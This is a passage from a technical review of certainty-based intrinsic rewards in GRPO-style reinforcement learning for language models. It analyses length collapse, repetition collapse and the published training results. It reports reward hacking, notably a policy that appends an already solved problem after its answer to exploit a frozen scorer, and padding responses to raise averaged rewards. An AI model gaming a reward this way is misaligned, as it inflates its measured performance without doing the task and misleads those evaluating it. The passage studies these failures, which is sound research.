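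Clipping does not slow this down in He and colleagues' default setup, which makes only one update per batch. The new and old probabilities are still identical when the software computes that update, so there is nothing to clip. With several updates per batch, clipping can matter. *DAPO* points out that with $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 gains nothing from rising above 0.012 within one batch, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit.

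The derivation also applies to responses that don't loop. A short response with unusually low entropy would get the same advantage of 2.65 if the other seven rollouts in its group tied at a lower score.

### What the sharpening theorem proves

He and colleagues argue that all intrinsic rewards sharpen the policy, meaning that they concentrate probability on what it already prefers. Their argument starts from training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. If the rewards stayed fixed and training continued until the objective could rise no further, the resulting policy would be

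$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before the update. Each response's probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward, and the results are rescaled to sum to one.

Their Theorem 1 covers majority voting. Responses with the majority answer have their probability multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$ and the others by 1. If $p$ is the share of probability on the majority answer, its new value is

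$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

With $\beta=1$, a share of 40% becomes 64%, and repeating the step gives 83% and then 93%. Real updates move the share only part of the way. Under the theorem's two assumptions, the share still converges to 100%, and the gap to 100% eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each update.

The first assumption is that the majority answer never changes, and the second is that every update makes progress. In the main text, He and colleagues require only that the share keep rising, which isn't enough because a share can rise forever without passing 60%. The proof in their appendix uses a stronger condition, that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum.

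They tested the prediction on four problems from MATH-500, a set of competition questions, training on one problem at a time with 1,024 rollouts. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. This supports the theorem under the conditions it describes, but a vote among 1,024 responses is much steadier than one among the 8 used in their main experiments.

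He et al. call the limit a deterministic policy, but only the answer becomes certain. The responses that lead to the majority answer keep their relative probabilities. If the short answer, the solution and the padded response all gave that answer, their probabilities would all be multiplied by the same factor. The theorem therefore predicts neither length collapse nor repetition collapse.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove the same property for a KL penalty with its two distributions swapped. An ideal update multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor. They also show that in practice, when a policy repeatedly learns from its own samples with the same reward for every response, sampling noise alone lowers its entropy on average, provided that entropy is a concave function of the model's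 parameters along each update. This result doesn't apply directly to GRPO, which makes no reward-driven update when all rewards in a group are equal, but it shows that a policy can narrow without any reward for certainty.

Theorem 1 also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. In another test, He and colleagues sampled 8 responses to each of 1,024 prompts, computed the majority-voting rewards once, and kept them fixed for 1,024 updates. The reward reached its maximum, which they take as confirmation that the predicted endpoint can be reached. Accuracy on three other sets of maths problems fell to zero, which the theorem does not predict.

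### Why the argument fails for averaged rewards

Proposition 1 extends the argument to other intrinsic rewards, including both entropy rewards. The proof, which He and colleagues describe as a sketch, relies on a property they call reward–confidence monotonicity, meaning that a more probable response earns a higher reward. An update would then make the preferred response more probable, which would raise its reward and lead to further updates in its favour.

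The sketch verifies this property only for the probability reward and majority voting. In the worked example, the trajectory-level reward violates it for every pair of responses.

| Response | Probability of the whole response | Trajectory-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.0067 | −1.0 |
| Solution | $1.9\times10^{-22}$ | −0.5 |
| Padded response | $2.4\times10^{-26}$ | −0.059 |

The most probable response gets the lowest reward. Among responses of equal length, more probable responses do get higher rewards, because dividing all the totals by the same number doesn't change their order. The token-level reward can fail to rank responses by probability even when their lengths are equal. In the two-token vocabulary with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, both one-token responses earn −0.056, although one is 99 times more probable.

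He and colleagues exclude self-certainty from the proposition and say that it needs a separate analysis. The two entropy rewards appear to need one too. The oversight probably comes from how the framework treats length. It writes each reward as an increasing function $\psi$ of an average $z$, with $\psi(z)=z$ for the trajectory-level reward and $\psi(z)=\exp(Tz)$ for the probability reward. Both increase with $z$ at any given length, but the second also depends on the length $T$, so the two rewards can rank responses differently when their lengths differ.

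Their own appendix gives a better guide to what the averaged reward favours. Substituting it into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/(\beta T)}.$$

The response's probability under the current policy, $\pi_\theta$, appears with an exponent that shrinks as the response gets longer. This factor equals $e^{m/\beta}$, where $m$ is the average log-probability. With $\beta=0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the factor is about 61,000 times larger for the padded response than for the solution. The padded response was initially about 8,100 times less probable than the solution, so it becomes about 7.6 times more probable. Averaged rewards concentrate the policy on the responses with the highest average certainty, which need not be the most probable ones.

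The short answer is still the most probable of these three texts after that calculation, but with a starting probability of 0.0067, it would appear in only about one response in 150. A solution can be worded in an enormous number of ways, and together these wordings can account for most of what the policy writes, even though each has a tiny probability. If they all averaged −0.5, the update would favour them as a group over the short answer by a factor of about 270,000.

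The formula can't exactly predict the results of the 2026 experiments because both comparisons leave out the KL penalty by default. With $\beta$ at zero, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-reward responses, but actual training moves toward them in small steps, and the rewards change along the way.

### The exponential in the probability reward

The probability reward is the exponential of the sum of log-probabilities, so it ranks responses in the same order as the sum but makes the differences between long responses extremely small. The short answer earns 0.0067, while the solution and the padded response both earn less than $10^{-21}$. With $\beta=0.04$, the ideal update would multiply the short answer's probability by 1.18 before rescaling and leave the other two practically unchanged.

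GRPO could in principle correct for this, because dividing by the standard deviation scales even tiny differences up to a normal size. But if the software adds a constant such as $10^{-6}$ to the denominator, eight different solutions with rewards near $10^{-22}$ all get advantages of practically zero. A 32-bit float also can't represent a positive value below about $10^{-45}$, so at −0.5 per token, any response much longer than 200 tokens would get a reward of exactly zero.

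But if a group includes one short answer, that answer's reward of 0.0067 is far above such a constant, so it gets an advantage of almost 2.65 against seven solutions. Under this reward, groups of only long responses may have almost no effect on the policy, while any group with a short response strongly reinforces that response. That would push the policy towards brevity more strongly than the sum's ordering alone suggests.

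He and colleagues suggest correcting the bias towards brevity with the average log-probability or the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The geometric mean is 0.37 for the short answer, 0.61 for the solution and 0.94 for the padded response. This removes the exponential shrinkage with length, but it ranks the padded response first. The average log-probability, which is the trajectory-level reward, gives the same ranking because the geometric mean is its exponential.

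### Averaging in the loss

GRPO divides by response length again in its objective, through the factor $1/T_i$. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) uses both divisions. Its reward is the average log-probability that a second model assigns to the response's tokens, and its loss then averages over those tokens again. The average in the reward affects which responses have a positive advantage, while the average in the loss affects how strongly the update changes the probability of each token in those responses.

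*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that the average in the loss creates a length bias of its own. A positive advantage raises the probability of tokens more in a short response than in a long one, and a negative advantage lowers it less in a long response than in a short one. When training rewards correct answers, this favours shorter responses among the correct ones and longer responses among the incorrect ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly concludes that GRPO training on only correct responses favours short outputs, and training on only incorrect ones favours long outputs.

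Liu and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO, which replaces the response length in the loss with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens. It also drops the division by the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, rewarding correct answers. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong responses substantially shorter on the test problems.

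*DAPO* instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group. The table shows the weights for a group consisting of the solution and the padded response, leaving out the advantages and factors common to both.

| Loss | Weight of each solution token | Weight of each padded-response token | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1/100 | 1/1,000 | 1 : 1 |
| DAPO | 1/1,100 | 1/1,100 | 1 : 10 |
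| Dr. GRPO | 1/8,192 | 1/8,192 | 1 : 10 |

Within one group, DAPO and Dr. GRPO give the two responses the same relative weights. *HISPO* (2026) notes that DAPO gives longer-than-average responses a larger share of the total gradient than GRPO does. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that DAPO's loss consistently produced longer responses than GRPO's, but not necessarily more accurate ones.

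One reason *DAPO* gives for its loss is that very long samples often contain gibberish and repeated words, which GRPO's average penalises too weakly. This makes sense when such samples have negative advantages, but a certainty reward can give them positive ones, and DAPO's loss would then reinforce the repetition more strongly than GRPO's. With one padded response and seven solutions, the advantages are 2.65 and −0.38. GRPO pushes each token of the padded response 0.7 times as hard as it pushes each solution token in the opposite direction. With DAPO or Dr. GRPO, the ratio is seven.

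For a short response, the relative push is larger under GRPO. If a five-token answer became more certain than the seven solutions, it would also have an advantage of 2.65. The push on each of its tokens would be 140 times as large as the push on each solution token under GRPO, and seven times as large under either of the other losses. All else being equal, GRPO's averaging should therefore speed up length collapse once short responses are the most certain, while the other losses should speed up the spread of loops.

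Removing the division by the standard deviation also makes the lone loop's advantage proportional to the gap $\delta$ between its score and the others', at $\delta(N-1)/N$. Among eight rollouts, a gap of 0.441 gives an advantage of 0.386 and a gap of 0.001 gives 0.0009, whereas standard GRPO gives 2.65 for both. The loop still has a positive advantage, but trivial differences in certainty no longer count as much as large ones.

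Both 2026 comparisons trained with verl, an open-source library. Liu and colleagues found that verl's implementation of PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives, divided the loss by response length, as did the other four implementations they examined. According to verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* documentation, separate settings now let users change how the loss is averaged and turn off the division by the standard deviation. Two studies that both report using GRPO in verl may therefore differ considerably in how they weighted long responses relative to short ones.

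## Training reports from the authors of the methods

Four papers from May and June 2025 introduced most of the rewards analysed above. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented EM-RL, which rewards low entropy. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* presented RENT, which rewards low token-level entropy averaged over the response. *Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) presented RLSC, which rewards the probability of the whole response. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presented Intuitor, which rewards average self-certainty.

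All four papers report higher accuracy without using correct answers in training. Li and colleagues present shorter responses as a benefit, while Zhao and colleagues present longer ones as a sign of better reasoning.

### The reported gains

Three of the papers give accuracy on MATH-500.

| Method | Model | Training problems | Updates | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RENT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 itself | Not stated | 76.2% | 82.3% |
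| RLSC | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 10 or 20 | 51.4% | 72.6% |
| Intuitor | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH training set | 58 | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Intuitor | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH training set | 117 | 63.6% | 75.0% |

Agarwal and colleagues report that Qwen-7B trained with EM-RL performed as well as or better than Qwen-7B trained on 60,000 labelled examples with GRPO or RLOO, a similar algorithm. They also lowered entropy without training, by adjusting the logits at each position as the model generated text. With this adjustment, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or beat GPT-4o on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark. Some of the benefit of certainty therefore doesn't depend on training. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the adjustment stops once entropy reaches a set floor, a safeguard that the training rewards lack.

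Part of the gain from training comes from formatting, because graders often reject a correct answer that isn't in the requested form. To control for this, the RENT experiments included a reward that only checked the format. Across six models and five benchmarks, RENT beat the format reward in 25 of 30 cases. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy rose from 50.2% to 57.7% with RENT, and to 52.8% with either the format reward or a random reward of 0 or 1. Rewards that don't measure certainty therefore produced about a third of RENT's gain on this model.

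RENT mostly trained models on the test problems, without the answers. The exception was GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems with separate training and test sets. The RENT paper cites its GSM8K results as evidence that the method generalises. Mistral-7B gained 11.1 points there, but the other five models gained between 0.2 and 1.1, some of them with little room to improve because they started above 90%. The format reward did better than RENT for three of the six models.

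The RLSC results have a similar weakness, because some of the 21-point gain on MATH-500 may reflect the model learning to respond in a usable form. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the untrained Qwen model "often fails to function properly" under their evaluation. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 13.3% to 26.7%, or from four problems solved to eight, but the model was trained on these same problems. The smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 26.8 points on MATH-500 and lost 3.4 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

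Intuitor's largest gain was with Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose GSM8K score rose from 0.2% to 71.1%. Before this training, the model responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Training made its responses shorter and more coherent, so a certainty reward can reduce repetition when the model starts out with a lot of it.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether training on maths problems improved programming. Their method raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO with correct answers left it at 8.5%. Maths formatting can't explain this result, but instruction-following may have contributed. In one of their examples, the GRPO-trained model returned the placeholder "YOUR CODE HERE" unchanged.

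Intuitor's maths gains came within the first 10 updates, by which point Qwen2.5-3B scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH-500. After 58 updates, it scored 79.2% and 61.2%, differences small enough to be noise. Its programming scores kept improving after the maths scores had levelled off. GRPO with correct answers was behind on maths at update 10, with 75.8% and 59.6%, but finished ahead, with 82.6% and 63.6%.

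### A sum or an average in EM-RL

Later papers disagree about whether the EM-RL reward is divided by response length. He and colleagues list both its token-level and trajectory-level versions with the division. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* gives both as plain sums. That survey includes the division for EM-FT, a companion method that uses entropy directly as the loss, so leaving it out for EM-RL looks deliberate. Zhao and colleagues also describe the EM-RL reward as "the negative sum of token-level entropy", although they used an average in their own test of an entropy reward.

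These descriptions suggest a sum, but only the training code could confirm this, because code can divide by length even when the published formula doesn't, as Liu and colleagues found for PPO.

The difference can reverse the direction of training. According to the survey, EM-RL computes a response's advantage by subtracting the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt, without dividing by the standard deviation. Applied to the three example responses from the formal analysis, with their log-probabilities as the reward, this gives:

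| Response | Advantage from sums | Advantage from averages |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | +49.5 | −0.72 |
| Solution | −18.0 | +0.03 |
| Padded response | −31.5 | +0.69 |

Summing the reward over tokens reinforces the short answer and discourages the other two, while averaging it mainly reinforces the padded response. A later experiment that uses an averaged token-level reward therefore tests RENT's reward, whatever name it is given, and is poor evidence about how a summed EM-RL reward would fail.

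### Shorter responses in RLSC

Li and colleagues derive their reward from majority voting. Instead of counting matching answers, they propose maximising the probability that two independent responses are identical:

$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[p(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is the expected value of the probability reward. For each question, the policy writes 16 responses at temperature 0.5, and the software adds up the log-probabilities of each response's tokens without dividing by length. The loss is

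$$-\big(p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)+\alpha\big)\log p_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability at the time of sampling. The basic version has $\alpha=0$, but Li and colleagues found that even a small value such as 0.1 improved the results.

The constant $\alpha$ greatly reduces the short answer's advantage in the earlier example. The short answer had a probability of 0.0067 and the solution about $10^{-22}$, so with $\alpha=0$ the short answer would get practically all the weight. With $\alpha=0.1$, the weights are 0.1067 and 0.1, a difference of only 7%. For the probability of a 300-token response to equal the constant, its average token probability would have to be about 0.992.

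The constant therefore removes most of the bias towards short responses, but also most of the reward for certainty. The resulting objective is close to training the model on all its own responses with equal weight. The expected update from such training is zero, because the model already produces each response as often as its probability implies. Huang and colleagues showed that sampling noise can still narrow the policy in this kind of training. Some of RLSC's gain may come from this narrowing rather than from the probability reward.

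Li and colleagues report shorter responses as a benefit. They write that their models learned to find answers early and avoid redundant reasoning, and that the trend held on all their benchmarks, but they did not measure response length.

Their main example is also unreliable. The printed problem defines a function as $ax^2$ for $x\ge a$ and $ax+2a$ for $x<a$, and asks for the smallest $a$ at which its graph meets the line $y=2017$ at least twice. No such $a$ exists. For positive $a$, each part meets the line at most once, the first only if $a$ is at most about 12.6 and the second only if $a$ is above about 43.9, so they never both meet it. For negative $a$, only the second part can meet the line, and only once. The trained model's response instead finds the largest $a$ for which the graph meets every horizontal line, which is 2, and the paper marks this as correct. Perhaps Li and colleagues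 printed the wrong question, but the example is weak evidence that brevity came with clearer reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues tested a closely related reward, the summed log-probability, on Qwen2.5-3B, and response length and accuracy both fell sharply. RLSC's accuracy rose, so its responses had evidently not lost necessary reasoning by the time training stopped. But after only 10 or 20 updates, and without length measurements, harmless shortening cannot be distinguished from the start of length collapse.

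### Longer responses and the case for self-certainty

Zhao and colleagues say they chose self-certainty partly because it is reportedly less biased towards long responses than entropy or perplexity. They take this claim from two earlier papers, one about choosing the best of several finished responses and the other about perplexity on long texts. A measure can work well for choosing among responses from a fixed model and still fail as a reward, because training changes the responses.

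Intuitor's reward is also an average, so adding tokens can raise it. If self-certainty is less biased, the reason must be how it scores individual tokens.

The experiments in their appendix are better evidence. After a few updates with an averaged entropy reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote the same character whatever the prompt, which is a clear case of repetition collapse. Intuitor made the same model less repetitive. Qwen2.5-3B reached similar peak accuracy with both rewards during two passes through the training set. Accuracy then stayed near its peak with Intuitor, but with the entropy reward it declined steadily and responses grew longer.

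Rewarding averaged log-probability also failed on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where responses became longer and accuracy fell. Zhao and colleagues conclude that averaging replaces the bias towards short responses with a bias towards long ones. They tested the sum on the 3-billion-parameter model and the average on the smaller one, so the experiment doesn't establish this as a general rule. The smaller model already produced repetitive text, which gave the averaged reward many predictable tokens to reinforce.

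Intuitor's responses grew longer too. On Qwen2.5-3B, they became much longer than those from GRPO with correct answers, and the larger Qwen models generally showed the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues interpret the extra length as more detailed reasoning. In a separate run on programming data, they examined responses to ten problems and found that the model first learned to write valid code, then began to explain its approach before the code. This supports their interpretation, though ten problems are a small sample. In these runs, self-certainty was more stable than entropy, but it still affected response length.

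### The appended problem

In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues saw a different kind of failure when they compared two ways of computing self-certainty during training. The online scorer was the policy itself, which changed with every update, and the offline scorer was a frozen copy of the original model. Each update used 224 responses.

Around update 100, the policy began to exploit the frozen scorer by appending another, already solved problem after its answer. Response length jumped and accuracy on the validation problems collapsed. The paper doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, but the grader may have read the appended problem's answer instead of the answer to the original question.

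The exploit increases the reward because, as with the padded response in the formal analysis, the extra text raises the average without improving the solution. But an appended problem doesn't have to repeat any phrase, so a check for repetition could miss this exploit.

Training remained stable under the online scorer, and the exploit did not appear. This is plausibly because a frozen scorer always gives the same text the same score, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing different text. With an online scorer, the policy can also raise its reward by becoming more certain of the text it already writes. But it still has an incentive to append easy material, because this raises the average.

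Zhao and colleagues' results with Qwen2.5-7B suggest that online self-certainty does not always prevent reward exploitation, although they conclude that it does. Even before training, the model tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one. Training with the original Intuitor settings, which used the online scorer, made this habit worse, and they describe the result as severe collapse at the very start of training. They got a stable run by simplifying the system prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more responses per problem.

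The prompt may also have mattered for the smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. Its prompt includes an instruction to stop immediately after the boxed answer, which discourages appended problems. If both scorers were tested with that prompt, it can't explain the difference between them, but it may have helped keep the online run stable.

The result also depends on how training uses the score. Zhao and colleagues also tried using self-certainty directly as a loss, so that each update changed the probabilities to increase certainty at every position. This raised accuracy at first and then caused collapse. GRPO instead uses the score only to decide which sampled responses to reinforce.

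### Sensitivity to settings and the length of the runs

Several of Intuitor's failures depended on the training settings. Qwen2.5-7B improved briefly and then got worse at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, but trained stably at $1\times10^{-6}$. Incomplete questions could push a model towards repetitive text, although it usually recovered when training returned to cleaner data. Llama3.2-3B-Base never rose above its near-zero starting accuracy, probably because it hadn't learned the chat format.

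The KL penalty had little effect on maths scores but a large effect on programming scores. With a weight of 0.005, Qwen2.5-3B reached 61.2% on MATH-500 and 15.3% on LiveCodeBench. Without the penalty, it reached 59.8% on MATH-500, and its LiveCodeBench score fell from 9.3% before training to 8.1%. The paper's list of settings gives the weight as 0.0005, but this is probably a misprint, because the results for 0.005 match the headline figures exactly.

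The RENT experiments point to another weakness of averaging over the whole response. Before training, certainty near the end of a response correlated most strongly with accuracy, while certainty near the beginning had little relation to it. Certainty in the final answer alone was not a good guide to accuracy either. RENT gives every token equal weight, so a policy can raise its reward by making the opening of a response more predictable, even though there is little reason to expect this to improve the answer. The paper warns that overconfidence could make the method "fail catastrophically", but it doesn't report response lengths, and its evidence against collapse includes only two printed responses.

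The early gains were real in the settings tested, even after allowing for formatting, but the runs were too short to show whether the gains would last. Intuitor's 58 updates covered the 7,500 training problems about once, and its longest comparison with the entropy reward covered them twice. He et al. later found that accuracy under intrinsic rewards rose and then fell as training continued. In October 2026, researchers were still investigating whether average self-certainty could sustain its gains, and *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* proposed replacing the average with comparisons between responses.

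## Controlled comparison on mathematics: different rewards fail differently

The papers that introduced these rewards used different models, problems and run lengths, so two rewards may have failed differently for other reasons. He and colleagues trained one model on one set of problems with five rewards. Responses became very short with the probability reward and very long with both averaged entropy rewards, while majority voting and self-certainty declined slowly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, ran a smaller comparison in which training with averaged entropy rewards sometimes ended with responses suddenly getting shorter instead.

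### Five rewards on one model

The model was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has had no instruction tuning, and the problems came from DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths questions. By default, each update used 64 prompts with 8 rollouts each and allowed up to 7,168 tokens per response. One pass through the problems took about 266 updates. He et al. tuned the settings separately for each reward. This gave every reward a fair chance, but the runs may differ in more than the reward.

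| Reward | Averaged over tokens? | Reported failure |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | No, scores the final answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Yes | Gradual decline |
| Probability | No, multiplies | Length collapse |
| Token-level entropy | Yes | Repetition collapse |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Yes | Repetition collapse |

Neither majority voting nor self-certainty collapsed within one pass. In a separate run, majority voting at first matched or beat training with correct answers. Accuracy then fell slowly while the reward kept rising, which is still a failure of the reward.

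The results appear only as curves, but the plot axes show rough sizes. Mean response length in the comparison ranges from near zero to about 6,000 tokens or more. In further runs at temperature 1, the length axis ends at 1,000 to 1,250 tokens for the probability reward, about 1,300 for self-certainty and 6,000 for both entropy rewards, so the long responses must come from the entropy rewards. If responses that finished averaged 1,000 tokens, about 81% of responses would have to hit the length limit to produce a mean of 6,000.

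Accuracy was low throughout. The accuracy scales end at 6% for AIME 2024, 4.5% for AIME 2025 and 32% for AMC 2023, an easier competition. He and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem, which reduces noise, but 4.5% of a 30-problem exam is only between one and two problems. Most of the information about accuracy therefore comes from AMC.

They also report that majority voting and self-certainty kept a higher label accuracy. For majority voting, label accuracy is how often the most common answer is correct, and for the other rewards it is how often the highest-scoring response is correct. Because voting among eight responses is a different test from choosing one, label accuracy can't be used to rank majority voting against the other rewards.

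### Whether the long responses were repetitive

He and colleagues attribute the long responses to averaging, which they say "encourages the model to pad sequences with repetitive text". This explanation is consistent with the arithmetic of averaged rewards and with the curves. But they did not measure repeated text in this comparison, and they print no response from the collapsed models.

Long, low-entropy responses could also contain appended problems, like those Zhao and colleagues found when a policy exploited a frozen scorer. The best direct evidence for repetition is their own entropy experiment, in which a smaller Qwen model wrote one character over and over. The long responses are therefore most likely repetitive, but the comparison itself shows only a collapse to maximum or near-maximum length.

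The explanation also doesn't account for self-certainty, which is an average too. If averaging were enough to cause padding, rewarding self-certainty should have caused it, yet responses stayed near 1,000 tokens in the runs at temperature 1. He and colleagues call self-certainty "less aggressive" because it compares each distribution with a uniform one, but they don't explain why that would prevent padding.

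One possible reason is that self-certainty gives most of its weight to tokens the model will almost never choose. Take a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and two positions in a response:

| Distribution at the position | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on one token, 0.01 spread over the other 999 | 0.125 | 4.6 |
| About 0.1 on each of ten tokens, 0.000001 spread over the other 990 | 2.30 | 13.6 |

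The entropy reward is higher at the first position, where the next token is nearly certain, but self-certainty is much higher at the second, where ten tokens are equally likely and all others have very low probability. A loop of predictable tokens therefore does not necessarily score higher on self-certainty than ordinary reasoning.

The entropy plots are consistent with this. In the runs at temperature 1, the entropy axis extends from about 1.0 to 1.8 for self-certainty and from zero to between 1.0 and 1.25 for token-level entropy. All these runs started from the same model, so entropy must have risen in at least one self-certainty run. But Zhang and colleagues saw entropy fall steadily under all three of their averaged rewards, including self-certainty, so the effect probably depends on the model or the settings.

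### What the probability reward tests

He and colleagues attribute length collapse to the multiplication of token probabilities, and add that length normalisation "would likely mitigate this bias". The trajectory-level reward partly tests this conjecture. It avoided short responses but produced very long ones instead.

However, the two rewards differ in more than averaging. The probability reward is also an exponential, which can round to zero for long responses, and this probably mattered here. The plots imply that the untrained model wrote roughly 1,000 tokens per response with an entropy of about 1 per token. A typical response would then have a total log-probability near −1,000, and even in 64-bit arithmetic the exponential of anything below about −745 rounds to zero. Unless the software handled such values specially, only unusually short or predictable responses could get a nonzero reward.

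A cleaner test would change one feature at a time. Zhao and colleagues' run with the summed log-probability also shortened responses sharply, so summing can cause the problem without an exponential, though their run used a different model. The remaining combination is the exponential of the average log-probability, which is the geometric mean. He and colleagues suggest it but don't include it in the comparison.

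### Training on one problem at a time

To see what an update reinforces, He and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 random problems from MATH-500. They used REINFORCE with the trajectory-level entropy reward, making 100 passes over each problem with 8 rollouts per pass. They tracked whether greedy decoding gave the right answer and whether the highest-reward rollout was right.

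Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct for three of the 25 problems. Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. For the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether or not it was correct. With so few problems, the true rate of change could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but even the upper end is a minority of problems.

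The highest-reward rollout helps explain the exceptions. For the two problems that improved, it was usually correct even while the greedy answer was wrong, so training moved the model towards the better answer. For the problem that got worse, it alternated between right and wrong.

In a second test, they trained on six problems for which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong. Greedy answers to two other problems still changed from wrong to right. These were the same two that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so they were probably easy to correct with any training that sharpened the policy. Training on wrong answers can therefore help on other problems, but this test doesn't show how often that happens.

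These experiments also limit the claim that the trajectory-level reward leads to repetition. After 100 updates, some greedy responses still ended in the right answer, so those responses weren't endless loops. Training on one problem is a special case, but averaging evidently doesn't always produce loops immediately.

### Early gains from shorter, better-formatted answers

Zhang and colleagues compared three rewards, self-certainty, token-level entropy and trajectory-level entropy, all averaged over the response. They note that they added the division by length to the trajectory-level reward, which supports the view that EM-RL originally used the sum. They trained on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set, with 128 problems per update, 8 rollouts per problem and a KL weight of 0.005. The longest runs lasted 80 updates, or about 1.4 passes through the training set.

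The table gives MATH-500 accuracy before training, the best accuracy among the checkpoints at updates 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the accuracy at update 80.

| Model | Before | Self-certainty | Trajectory-level | Token-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3%, 45.4% | Collapsed by 20 | 54.0%, collapsed by 40 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1%, 53.2% | 70.4%, 66.5% | 74.8%, 70.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1%, 52.2% | 62.9%, 57.9% | 79.8%, 78.8% |
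| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2% | 67.0%, 67.0% | 66.5%, 66.5% | 70.0%, 67.2% |

With self-certainty as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B improved early and then fell below their starting scores. *No Free Lunch* summarises its results this way, but several other runs were still far above their starting scores at update 80. The paper also calls the three rewards partially equivalent because each lowers the policy's entropy under simplifying assumptions, though training Qwen3-4B on them produced scores up to 27 points apart.

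Much of the early gain came from formatting. Zhang and colleagues sorted the MATH-500 responses of Qwen2.5-3B by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required box. The counts match the self-certainty run.

| Updates | Right and boxed | Right but not boxed | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

Accuracy rose by about six points in the first 20 updates, although the model found two fewer right answers. By update 40, it found another 28 fewer. *No Free Lunch* reports 235 right answers at update 40, but its own breakdown adds up to 261 right answers and 235 wrong ones, so the two totals appear to be swapped. The number of right answers still fell, but by about half as much as the paper states.

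Shorter responses helped with formatting because the limit on MATH-500 was 3,072 tokens, and an untrained model could find the answer but run out of tokens before boxing it. Asked for the remainder of a polynomial division, Qwen3-1.7B reached the correct $-13x+3$ after about 2,800 tokens. The rest of its response was about whether to write this as $3-13x$, and it hit the limit without boxing the answer. After 40 updates with the token-level reward, the model solved the problem directly and boxed the answer.

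This may also explain why Qwen3-4B got better on one test and worse on another. With the token-level reward, it gained almost 20 points on MATH-500. On AIME 2025, where the limit was 20,480 tokens, it solved 13 of 26 problems before training, 16 after 20 updates and 8 after 80. Shorter responses help most when the limit is tight and can hurt when a problem needs long reasoning. A change of a few problems on one exam is weak evidence, but averaged rewards can evidently make a model look better partly by making it stop sooner.

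### Sudden shortening with averaged rewards

Four of the runs collapsed, and all four used one of the averaged entropy rewards. Zhang and colleagues describe collapse as extremely large gradients and a sudden, drastic fall in response length. On Qwen2.5-3B, the trajectory-level run had collapsed by update 20 and the token-level run by update 40. On the instruction-tuned version of the model, the token-level run had collapsed by update 60 and the trajectory-level run by update 80.

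This is the opposite of what He and colleagues saw with the same two rewards, and it contradicts the idea that averaging prevents length collapse. The two studies differ in model, problems, batch size and KL penalty, any of which could contribute. The model, the training problems and the averaging can't explain the difference on their own, because Zhao and colleagues had also trained Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH training set with an averaged entropy reward, and the model's responses grew longer.

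The large gradients suggest that the update is partly the cause. Once a few short responses score slightly above the rest, GRPO's averaging in the loss and its division by the standard deviation could make the policy change abruptly. This is only a hypothesis, because Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the loss.

### The loss of transition words

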